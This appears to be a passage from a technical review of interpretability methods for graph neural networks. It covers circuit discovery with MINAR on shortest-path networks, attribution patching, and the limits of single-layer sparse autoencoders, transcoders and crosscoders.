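Steering a feature changes one layer's embeddings, but it doesn't show how earlier layers computed the feature. He et al. developed MINAR to find circuits, which are small connected parts of a network that reproduce one of its behaviours. A MINAR circuit runs through every layer, from input to output. As far as they know, MINAR is the first automated method for finding circuits in GNNs. They tried it first on networks that compute shortest paths, because theory predicts which connections such a network needs.

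### Shortest paths from repeated minima

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the distance from a source node to every other node of a graph whose edges have lengths. Each node $v$ holds an estimate $d_v$ of its distance. The source starts at 0, and all other nodes start at a number larger than any path, such as 1,000. In each step, every node updates its estimate:

$$d_v^{(k+1)} = \min_{u \in N(v)} \big\{ d_u^{(k)} + w_{uv} \big\}.$$

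Here $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The neighbourhood $N(v)$ includes $v$ itself at length 0, so a node can keep its current estimate. After $k$ steps, each node that the source can reach in at most $k$ edges holds the length of the shortest such path.

The example graph has three nodes, with node 1 as the source. Edge 1–2 has length 2, edge 2–3 has length 3, and edge 1–3 has length 7.

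| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Step 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Step 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In step 1, node 3 compares its own value of 1,000 with 0 + 7 through node 1 and 1,000 + 3 through node 2, and takes the smallest, 7. In step 2, the route through node 2 gives 2 + 3 = 5, which is shorter, so node 3 updates its value to 5.

A message-passing layer that aggregates with a minimum has almost the same form:

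$$h_v^{\ell+1} = f_{\text{up}}\Big(h_v^{\ell},\; \min_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{agg}}(h_u^{\ell}, w_{uv})\Big).$$

To copy Bellman-Ford, $f_{\text{agg}}$ only has to add its two inputs and $f_{\text{up}}$ to pass on the minimum. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, worked out how few weights this takes. If both functions are networks with two layers of weights, $f_{\text{agg}}$ needs two weights in its first layer (one for the neighbour's estimate and one for the edge length) and one in its second, while $f_{\text{up}}$ needs one in each layer. That makes five weights per message-passing layer, or ten for two steps of the algorithm.

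The weights don't have to equal 1. Suppose the first layer outputs half of each distance, so that nodes 2 and 3 hold 1 and 3.5. The second layer can double the neighbour's value and add the edge length, which gives node 3 the correct distance, 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. A neuron in the middle of the network can therefore hold a distance in arbitrary units.

Nerem and colleagues also proved that a penalty on the number of nonzero weights can force a network to learn the algorithm. If the penalised loss on a small, specially chosen set of graphs is close enough to its minimum, the network must approximate Bellman-Ford on graphs of any size. Gradient descent can't minimise a count directly, so in their experiments they penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values (an L1 penalty). A two-layer network trained this way had a test error of 0.006, compared with 0.288 without the penalty.

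### Estimating what each connection does

He and colleagues replicated this set-up. Their network has two message-passing layers and 18,240 connections between neurons, each with its own weight. (In this section, "connections" join neurons in the network, while "edges" join nodes in the input graph.)

The direct way to measure a connection's importance is activation patching. A clean run on the normal input $x$ gives the reference output. A second run uses a corrupted input $x'$ that lacks the information the task requires. A third run uses the clean input again, except that one connection carries its value from the corrupted run. In a simpler version, the third run removes the connection altogether. The score is the difference in output:

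$$\mathrm{ActPatch}(i,j) = \mathcal{L}\big(\Psi(x),\, \Psi^{\setminus (i,j)}(x)\big).$$

$\Psi$ is the network, $\Psi^{\setminus (i,j)}$ is the network without the normal signal from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as the squared difference. The third run must be done once for each connection, which in this network means 18,240 runs per input graph.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in neuron $i$'s activation, from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, by the sensitivity of the loss to neuron $j$:

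$$\mathrm{EAP}(i,j) = (z_i' - z_i)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\mathcal{L}\big(\Psi(x), \Psi(x')\big).$$

This comes from the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. Strictly, the estimate for a connection between two individual neurons should also include the connection's weight, which scales what neuron $j$ receives. The published formula omits it, probably because the method comes from language models, where whole components add vectors to a shared stream.

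A single gradient can also be misleading. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 5)$, with $x = 4$ in the clean run and $x = 10$ in the corrupted one. Patching raises its output from 0 to 5, but its slope at $x = 4$ is zero, so a gradient taken there gives an estimated effect of zero. The minimum over neighbours causes a similar problem, because the gradient flows only to the neighbour that currently supplies the minimum.

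The integrated-gradients form, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ inputs on the line between the corrupted and the clean one:

$$\text{EAP-IG}(i,j) = (z_i' - z_i)\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\mathcal{L}\Big(\Psi(x),\, \Psi\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)\Big).$$

With $m = 20$, the value used by He and colleagues, the inputs in the ReLU example run from 9.7 down to 4. The slope is 1 at 16 of the 20 points, so the estimate is 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, close to the true effect of 5. This takes about $m$ times as much computation as plain EAP.

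### Adapting the scores to graphs

A language-model circuit usually explains one prediction, the next word. In a GNN, an unrolled diagram of the computation would need a copy of each neuron for every node and would change with every input graph. He and colleagues keep one shared copy of each neuron. They average a connection's scores over the nodes of a graph, then over all graphs in the dataset $\mathcal{G}$, and take the absolute value last:

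$$\mathrm{EAP}(i,j) = \Bigg| \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{|V_G|} \sum_{v \in V_G} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{v}\big)\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\mathcal{L}\big(\Phi_v(G), \Phi_v(G')\big) \Bigg|.$$

$V_G$ is the set of nodes in $G$, and $\Phi_v$ is the GNN's output at node $v$. The average within each graph comes first, so a graph with 200 nodes counts as much as one with five.

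The corrupted graph $G'$ has the same nodes and edges as $G$, so each activation in one has a counterpart in the other. For shortest paths, the corruption sets every edge length to zero and reverses the starting values, giving 1,000 to the source and 0 to the rest. In the three-node example, Bellman-Ford then returns 0 everywhere instead of 0, 2 and 5.

The last step turns the scores into a circuit:

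1. Take the highest-scoring connection that is not yet in the circuit.
2. Among all complete paths from an input to an output through this connection, find the one with the highest total score.
3. Add the whole path to the circuit, and repeat $K$ times.

The search for the best path is fast because the network has no loops. Adding complete paths also guarantees a connected circuit that can run on its own as a small network, whereas keeping only the highest-scoring connections can leave fragments with no input or output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits made from the connections with the highest EAP-IG scores recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy. A slower method that removes connections one at a time recovered 79–99% with circuits of the same size.

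### The ten connections

In the shortest-path network, EAP and EAP-IG both found the ten connections that theory predicts. He and colleagues ran this ten-connection circuit alone on 300 test graphs of up to 200 nodes, although the training graphs had at most six nodes. Its error was 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing the circuit raised the error to about 21,871. The error measure divides the true distance by the predicted one, so such a large value suggests that many predictions were close to zero.

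They also tried two simpler scores. Scoring each connection by the size of its weight found the same ten connections. WeightGrad, which uses the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, was the only method to miss the minimal circuit, and its best circuit had 12 connections.

Four more networks with different random starting weights also learned to add the edge length and then take the minimum, but they used different neurons to do it. A label such as "neuron 58 holds the distance" therefore applies to only one of the five trained networks.

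An earlier version of the experiment led to a less predictable circuit. Its graphs had no edge from a node to itself, so the minimum covered only the neighbours, and the network had to compare the result with the node's own estimate. The 17-connection circuit shows how the first layer does this:

$$\min(a, b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b),$$

where $a$ is the best offer from a neighbour and $b$ is the node's own value. If $a = 7$ and $b = 5$, the ReLU gives 2, and 7 − 2 = 5. If $a = 5$ and $b = 7$, the ReLU gives 0, and the result is again 5. The trained weights implement this only approximately. For example, the two weights that should cancel are 0.5905 and −0.6102. But it is a specific mechanism that nobody built in, and He and colleagues could read it from the weights once the search had reduced the network to 17 connections.

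### Pruning after the network already works

He and colleagues then looked for the circuit at earlier stages of training. The full network performed well on the large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs. The final ten connections, taken alone from the network at that stage, did not. They worked on their own only from about epoch 3,000. In between, the search found larger circuits that did work:

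| Epoch | Connections in the circuit | Test error of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| About 3,000 | 10 | — |

In the version without self-edges, the minimal circuit appeared only after about 18,000 epochs, so test error is a poor measure of how simple a network is inside. Someone who wants an interpretable network may have to keep training with the sparsity penalty long after accuracy has stopped improving.

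Other researchers have found that regularisation removes leftover circuits that memorise training examples or rely on rough heuristics. He and colleagues conclude that these extra connections were different, because the early circuit needed them. The circuit did need them to produce the right output, but they may still have been duplicates. If two parallel paths each compute the correct distance and contribute half of it, either path alone predicts 2.5 instead of 5 and fails the test, even though it performs Bellman-Ford correctly up to a factor of two. Rescaling the output of the ten connections at epoch 1,000 would show whether they were already doing the whole computation.

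### Reachability as a by-product of distance

A second network had to predict distances and whether the source could reach each node. Breadth-first search (BFS) determines reachability by spreading a mark from the source one edge at a time. To make this possible, each node received a second input, which was 1 for the source and 0 for the others. The network predicted reachability with 100% accuracy on the test graphs.

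The circuit shows that it did not learn BFS. It has 11 of 18,432 connections and is almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. The reachability output is

$$-0.2927 \times (\text{neuron } 58) + 2.6463,$$

where neuron 58 holds the network's internal version of the distance. The output is positive, meaning "reachable", when the neuron is below about 9.04. An unreachable node still carries the large starting value and ends up far above this.

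The sparsity penalty probably favored the shortcut, because a separate BFS circuit would need several more weights, while reusing the distance needs only one more connection and a constant. A linear probe could easily have missed this, since it would decode reachability perfectly from the last layer without showing that the network had never computed it separately.

He and colleagues point out that even their large test set of graphs unlike the training graphs did not reveal the shortcut. Based on the circuit, a test set with very long edges should reveal it, because a reachable node at the end of such an edge would also exceed the cut-off, and the network would classify it as unreachable. If neuron 58 held distances in their original units, this would happen at a distance of about 9.

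The circuit's 11 connections classify 98.3% of nodes correctly, while always answering "reachable" would score 82.0%. About a tenth of the full network's improvement over that baseline therefore depends on connections outside the circuit.

### Seven algorithms in one network

The CLRS-30 benchmark consists of 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. He and colleagues trained one network on seven of them. Each task has its own encoder and decoder, but all seven share a processor that the network applies repeatedly. The processor has two layers and 99,712 connections. The last column of the table lists the inputs that the corruption sets to zero. "Position" is a number that identifies each node.

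| Task | Accuracy, 16 nodes | Accuracy, 80 nodes | Inputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.3% | source, position |
| Depth-first search | 70.7% | 36.4% | source, position |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths) | 93.4% | 81.5% | source, position, edge lengths |
| Prim (cheapest connecting tree) | 81.2% | 48.2% | source, position, edge lengths |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.8% | 82.6% | source, position, edge lengths |
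| Articulation points | 94.6% | 97.4% | position |
| Bridges | 78.7% | 88.2% | position |

An articulation point is a node whose removal would split the graph, and a bridge is an edge with the same property.

This network is less sparse, and ranking connections by weight no longer works well. The other three scores did better on most tasks. WeightGrad often beat EAP and EAP-IG, although it was the only method that had missed the minimal Bellman-Ford circuit. He and colleagues judged each circuit by measuring fidelity with the circuit removed and with only the circuit running.

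They then compared circuits built from 500 top-scoring connections and their paths, each less than 1% of the processor by their estimate. The circuits for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford overlapped strongly, and so did those for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. These overlaps make sense because the first three algorithms all depend on edge lengths, and the textbook methods for articulation points and bridges use depth-first search. Shared components could explain why training a GNN on related tasks together can improve its performance on each.

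Some of this overlap may come from the corruption, though. EAP scores a connection highly only if its activation changes between the clean and corrupted runs. The corruption removes the same inputs from Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman-Ford, so connections that carry edge lengths can score highly in all three and are less likely to do so in the other four tasks. The second group is harder to explain this way, because depth-first search and breadth-first search also lose the same inputs, yet depth-first search overlaps with articulation points and bridges instead. Removing only the positions in all seven tasks would allow a fairer comparison.

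It is also unclear what the second group shares. The network gets 29% of depth-first search predictions wrong even on graphs with 16 nodes, so the shared part can't be a reliable version of that algorithm. It may do something simpler, such as comparing node positions.

### What averaging over nodes can hide

Averaging over nodes loses little information in the Bellman-Ford network, where every node follows the same rule, but it could lose a lot in other networks. If a connection scores +4 at half of the nodes and −4 at the other half, its average is zero and the search skips it. Averaging also dilutes high scores that occur at only a few nodes, as mean pooling does with a rare motif, so the search could miss connections that matter only at a single nitro group. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent the cancellation, and replacing the mean with a maximum would also help with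 the dilution.

Averaging can also merge separate mechanisms, as happens to a mild degree in the network without self-edges. In the first step, a direct neighbour of the source gets its new distance from the source, and the correction term $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ is zero. The source keeps its value of 0 only because of the correction. The 17-connection circuit combines both cases and doesn't show which nodes use which part.

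Research on language models suggests that the usual tests would not reveal such a mixture. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, where 1 means a circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty one. The circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, so it looked like a good explanation of both. But 15% of its connections came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit.

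Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by their attribution patterns, then averaging within each group to find one circuit per group. One could group the nodes of a GNN in the same way and find separate circuits for the source and for nodes at different distances from it.

### Why sparsity makes this case easy

Sorting the weights by size also worked, which is the strongest reason for caution about the ten-connection result. The L1 penalty had pushed most of the other weights towards zero, so training had largely isolated the circuit before the method was applied. The experiment is therefore a fair check that the method returns the right answer when one is known, but not a hard test of the scores.

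Nerem and colleagues trained one-layer networks with and without the penalty, and both reached a training error of 0.002. On the test graphs, the error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it, and the weights of the unpenalised network did not settle into the sparse form of Bellman-Ford. All of He and colleagues' main experiments, including the one with the seven-task network, used an L1 penalty. An obvious next step would be to run the search on Nerem and colleagues' unpenalised networks, since the task and the target algorithm would stay the same.

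### Whether a circuit is unique

Even if a circuit works alone and the network fails without it, it may not be the only explanation of the network's behavior. In the sparse Bellman-Ford network it may be, because so few other weights are left. Evidence from language models suggests that denser networks will have other valid explanations.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalising any overlap with the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each was 100% accurate when run alone. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the combined total, though about 46 would be expected by chance.

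Each circuit also passed the removal test. Removing the first lowered accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 connections of the second circuit remained. The search explicitly rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task. So two almost entirely different circuits can each pass both tests that He and colleagues used for Bellman-Ford, running the circuit alone and removing it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many valid mechanisms for the task. But a search that picks around 1,200 of 32,500 connections can choose from a vast number of combinations, and it may find some that can do the task alone but that the full model doesn't rely on.

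Circuits can also differ in their connections without differing in what they compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one task, copying a word from earlier in a sequence, and varied how common the words were. Even when the words were equally common, repeated searches found circuits that shared only 38–79% of their combined connections on average. But the circuits mostly worked on the data used to find the others, and in the four larger models, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect a real difference in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

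The five Bellman-Ford networks are a simple example of different neurons implementing the same mechanism, which He and colleagues could recognise by reading the weights. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without first describing it, and they try it on transformers. He and colleagues compared the seven-task network's circuits only by their shared connections. A simpler test for that network would be to run the circuit for Dijkstra's algorithm with the encoder and decoder for Prim's and see whether it still solves the task.

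## What is lost when one layer is read on its own

A circuit runs through the whole network, but probes, concept searches and SAEs usually work on the node embeddings of a single layer. Later layers compute with more than those embeddings, so a feature that is present in them can still be a poor predictor of what the network does next.

### The edges that later layers use

A message-passing layer takes two inputs, the embeddings from the previous layer and the edges of the graph. A table of activations contains only the embeddings. Suppose four nodes hold the values (1, 1, 0, 0), and the next layer averages each node with its neighbours:

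| Edges | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two graphs have the same four node values but different edges. The first graph's edges leave the values unchanged, while the second graph's edges make all four equal. Maximum pooling then gives 1 for the first graph and 0.5 for the second, so no rule based on the four values alone can predict the output for both.

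After a few layers, the embeddings contain traces of the edges because earlier layers have used them, but these traces can be too weak to distinguish two graphs. For example, 2-methylpentane and 3-methylpentane can each be drawn as a graph of six carbons, without the hydrogens. If every carbon starts with the value 1 and each layer replaces a node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values, both molecules have the same values after one layer: three 1s, two 2s and a 3. After the second layer, 2-methylpentane has (2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5) and 3-methylpentane has (2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5), a difference that can't be predicted from the first layer's values alone.

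Storing the edges next to the activations takes very little extra space. It also lets a researcher keep the embeddings of one layer, give the remaining layers different edges and measure how the output changes. For a molecule classifier, this test would separate what the layer has already recorded about the bonds from what later layers still take from the graph. The altered graph should remain a plausible molecule so that the input stays similar to the training data.

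GraphCast uses a fixed mesh with the same edges in every forecast, so the edges can't explain why two forecasts differ. They still matter when comparing nodes, because an activation at a hub reaches several times as many neighbours in the next layer as the same activation elsewhere.

### Information outside the node embeddings

GraphCast's edge embeddings also carry information from layer to layer. Suppose layer 3 computes the difference in wind between two mesh nodes and stores it on the edge between them, and layer 10 adds it to the nodes. An SAE trained on the nodes at layer 8 would not detect that difference. MacMillan and Ouellette compare the edge embeddings to an attention mask and note that later versions of the architecture use attention explicitly.

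Leaving out the edge embeddings affects decoding and steering differently. Beylich and colleagues could ignore them when decoding intermediate layers because GraphCast's decoder doesn't use the mesh edges. Information in the edges at layer 8 can reach the forecast only through layers 9 to 16, which the decoding skips. The decoded forecast is therefore a correct reading of the nodes, but it may not reflect everything the network has computed by that layer.

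In each forecast step of the Hurricane Ida experiment, layers 9 to 16 received altered node embeddings together with edge embeddings that the first eight layers had computed before the alteration. This mismatch may have weakened the effect of steering.

Storage was one reason for leaving the edges out, but training a dictionary doesn't require all the edge embeddings. The mesh has eight times as many edges as nodes, so a random sixteenth of the 40 years of weather states would provide as many edge embeddings as there are node embeddings in 20 years of states. The node SAEs' error levelled off at about that amount of data. Storing this sample would take about 1.2 terabytes for one layer.

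Skip connections also bypass the layer under study, carrying an early layer's output past several others to a later stage. A GIN that pools every layer has such direct paths, as do the weather transformers Aurora and ArchesWeather. In ArchesWeather, the output of the first stage rejoins the main path near the end. When Beylich and colleagues decoded a layer in between, they also had to supply this early output, because the final layers take it as input. Part of the forecast "at layer 20" therefore comes from layer 4. Replacing the early output with its average over many forecasts would show how large that part is.

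These connections are worth checking in the code, because a published diagram may not match it. Beylich and colleagues found that Aurora's code uses the first stage's output twice, in a way that differs from the figure in its paper.

### How activations are arranged over the graph

Even if the edges never change, the positions of the active nodes do. With edges 1–2 and 3–4, moving the second 1 from node 2 to node 3 gives the values (1, 0, 1, 0), and averaging turns all four into 0.5. An SAE can't distinguish this case from the original, because it processes each node separately and its training loss is a sum over nodes. It would learn the same dictionary if the nodes of every cyclone were scattered across the globe. The dictionary therefore has no feature for "two active neighbours" unless earlier layers have put that information into single nodes. The next layer, however, can respond to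 this pattern.

In the fluid-flow experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, shifting the vortices required patterns over the whole mesh and pairs of features, and the dictionary supplied neither. Hu and Liu mapped features back onto the mesh, so a person can see how they are arranged, but the dictionary still doesn't include that arrangement. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, the autoencoder received molecule embeddings after pooling had removed the arrangement across atoms.

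Language model researchers have the same problem with word order. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that the standard SAE objective treats positions in a text as independent, so it can miss structure that spans several positions. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that features from earlier positions help reconstruct later embeddings. According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), features for broader concepts often activate at scattered positions rather than steadily through a passage.

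One proposed solution could carry over to graphs. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the dictionary into two parts and trains the first to have similar activations on adjacent words. An additional loss term discourages similar activations on different texts, since otherwise the features could become constant. On a graph, the first part could be trained to have similar activations on nodes that share an edge. This would suit cyclones, which cover several neighbouring mesh nodes. It would not suit a nitro group, where the nitrogen and the oxygens need different features, but the second part of the dictionary could represent those.

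*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds the known symmetries of the data into the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In its tests on three model architectures, the resulting features were more useful for probing than those of ordinary SAEs.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Even a small reconstruction error can contain important information. Suppose an embedding has two independent numbers. The first encodes a molecule's size and has a variance of 99. The second encodes whether the molecule is toxic and has a variance of 1. A dictionary that captures only the first explains 99% of the variance, but a toxicity classifier that ran on the reconstruction would do no better than chance.

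The errors are often larger than that. Li (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that public SAEs on small Pythia language models left between 6% and 22% of the variance unexplained. The missing part may not matter to the models, but it could contain a lot of information that the features don't cover.

MacMillan and Ouellette added the dictionary's reconstruction error back when they steered GraphCast, so their experiment couldn't reveal gaps in the dictionary. Even if all of the network's information about a storm's rainfall were in that error, the steered forecast would still contain normal rain.

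Running the later layers on the reconstruction alone, as Gao and colleagues did with GPT-4, would reveal such gaps. One could also remove all 32 active features at the storm's nodes, keeping only the error and the constant offset. If the storm survived, the features would be missing much of what sustains it, although unaltered neighbouring nodes and edges could also help restore it.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

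An SAE at layer 8 can show that a cyclone feature exists, but not which earlier features produced it or which later ones respond to it. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes several kinds of dictionary that address this by linking layers. A transcoder learns to imitate one component of the network, such as an MLP:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

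Here $z$ holds the sparse feature activations. An SAE reproduces its input, whereas a transcoder predicts the component's output from its input. Each transcoder feature therefore has a row of $W_{\text{in}}$ that shows what activates it and a column of $W_{\text{out}}$ that shows what it adds to the output. In a weather model, for example, one feature might activate on low pressure with strong rotation and add a change in wind.

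A cross-layer transcoder also allows features to affect later layers directly. In the notation of *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training them, the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}$ maps the features of layer $\ell$ to the output at layer $\ell'$, so the reconstruction is

$$\hat{h}^{\text{out}}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\, z_\ell + b_{\ell'}.$$

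A crosscoder extends an SAE to several layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains that a single set of feature activations reconstructs all of the layers, each through its own decoder matrix. A feature that persists from layer 4 to layer 12 therefore appears once, with a direction for each of the nine layers, instead of in nine unrelated dictionaries. An acausal crosscoder reconstructs the same layers it takes as input, while a causal one predicts later layers from earlier ones.

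There seems to be no published transcoder or crosscoder for a GNN yet. The language-model versions would have to be adapted for GraphCast. Its node update is an MLP that takes the node's own embedding and the sum of the incoming messages, so a transcoder for it would have 1,024 inputs and 512 outputs. It would show how a node processes the messages, but not which neighbour each part came from. The MLP that computes the messages would need a transcoder too, with 1,536 inputs (the embeddings of the edge and both of its nodes) and a separate set of activations for every edge. A crosscoder trained only on nodes wouldn't show which neighbour the information came from either, because it links a node to itself at other depths and not to its neighbours.

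Results with language models are mixed. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders are poor at learning features that really span several layers. It proposes constraining how a feature can vary across layers and hiding random layers during training.

Transcoders may also reveal less than expected. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features in its subtitle as "neurons in disguise". The paper also examined cross-layer transcoders for two language models. Features that did not match a neuron generally had more than 80% of their decoder norm in layers after their own, compared with only about half for a group of neuron-matching features in the late layers. If most features of a GNN's transcoder turned out to be hidden neurons of the MLP, examining those neurons directly would take less work.

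Researchers can also link separate SAEs by using gradients to predict how a change in one layer's features will affect the next layer's. Li shows why this often fails with TopK. Suppose $k = 1$, two features have scores of 0.50 and 0.49, and a change in the layer below lowers the first score to 0.48. The activations jump from (0.50, 0) to (0, 0.49), but the gradient prediction is (0.48, 0) because it keeps the original selection.

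On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. Li's correction repeats the selection after the predicted change. On one pair, it reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, but it was worse at predicting the effect on the model's output.

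GraphCast's SAEs also use TopK, so tracing the cyclone feature from layer 7 to layer 8 would probably run into the same problem. The simplest solution is to rerun the network after each change, which is exact and was also faster for the numbers of interventions Li timed.

### How reliable dictionary features are

Tracing a feature makes little sense if it would disappear with a different random seed. Most large tests of whether features persist across seeds used language models, so the numbers below may not hold for GNNs.

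Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. With about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 in their main experiment. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs have a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% do. They also compared different designs:

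| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older ReLU design gives the most reproducible features but the worst reconstruction. For TopK, stability falls as more features become active. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same trend, with about 64% of features stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and almost none at $k = 256$. The GraphCast SAE with the cyclone feature has $k = 32$, which is at the more stable end.

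Unstable features matter less to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than stable ones do. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, and still did much less harm to both. The unstable features also spanned similar subspaces in every run. The SAEs seem to find the same region of the embedding space but divide it up differently. In such a region, it is better to report the subspace than any single direction.

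Feature stability, meaning whether features reappear across seeds, is also a good measure for comparing a trained model with a random-weight control. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Counting stable features would give a numerical comparison between the trained and the random GraphCast.

Small GNNs would need a stricter threshold, though. In a layer with 16 neurons, a random direction has about an 11% chance of matching at least one of 128 random features at a threshold of 0.7. Hardly any feature could then count as unstable.

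A stable feature can still miss many examples of its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model texts that activate a feature, had the model write ten similar texts, and counted how many also activated the feature. They tested a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

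In a blind test, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. The 6% failure rate may be an underestimate, because Tian and colleagues excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled, including rare ones. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger.

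One known cause of missed activations is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one does. A "ring" feature in a molecule classifier might be inactive at aromatic rings because the dictionary has a separate feature for them. Someone who looked only at the atoms where the "ring" feature is active would not notice. The sensitivity test is easy to adapt to molecules by attaching a nitro group to many different ones and counting how often the supposed nitro feature activates.

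Completeness is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of the concepts a network represents. Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that reconstruction quality is the usual substitute, but it would miss the toxicity information in the example with two numbers. Across hundreds of language-model SAEs, they also found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were harder to interpret and more redundant. An average over all features can therefore overstate the quality of the features that matter most. Weighting each feature by its share of the activation would correct for this, and in GraphCast it would show how much of the code consists of grid-locked features.

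### The case for reading one layer

Reading one layer is still a sensible way to start, mainly because it takes less compute and memory. For GraphCast, a single-layer SAE with 4,096 features has about 4 million weights. A crosscoder with as many features for all 16 layers would have 67 million, nearly twice GraphCast's own 36.7 million parameters. A cross-layer transcoder with 4,096 features per layer would have more than 300 million. Either would also need activations from every layer. A molecule classifier with three layers of 64 neurons is small enough that it makes sense to examine every layer.

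Features in a single layer are also easier to check against external labels. A researcher can compare a feature's activation at each node with a label for that node, such as "cyclone" or "nitro group". For a feature that spans several layers and edges, the researcher would first have to decide at which layer and node to make the comparison.

The strongest argument is that an intervention tests a feature through the rest of the model. When MacMillan and Ouellette changed the cyclone feature at layer 8, the later layers used the real edges, the edge embeddings and the arrangement of the storm over the mesh, so they could find out whether the feature affected the forecast without describing any of these. An intervention also distinguishes a feature the network uses from one it only encodes.

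A clear effect is more informative than no effect. If removing the cyclone feature hadn't changed the forecast, the feature might have been irrelevant. But the same information could also have been in the edge embeddings, the reconstruction error or an overlapping feature, or later layers could have compensated for the removal. Before concluding that a feature is unused, a researcher should remove it at several consecutive layers and repeat the test with the edge embeddings altered as well.
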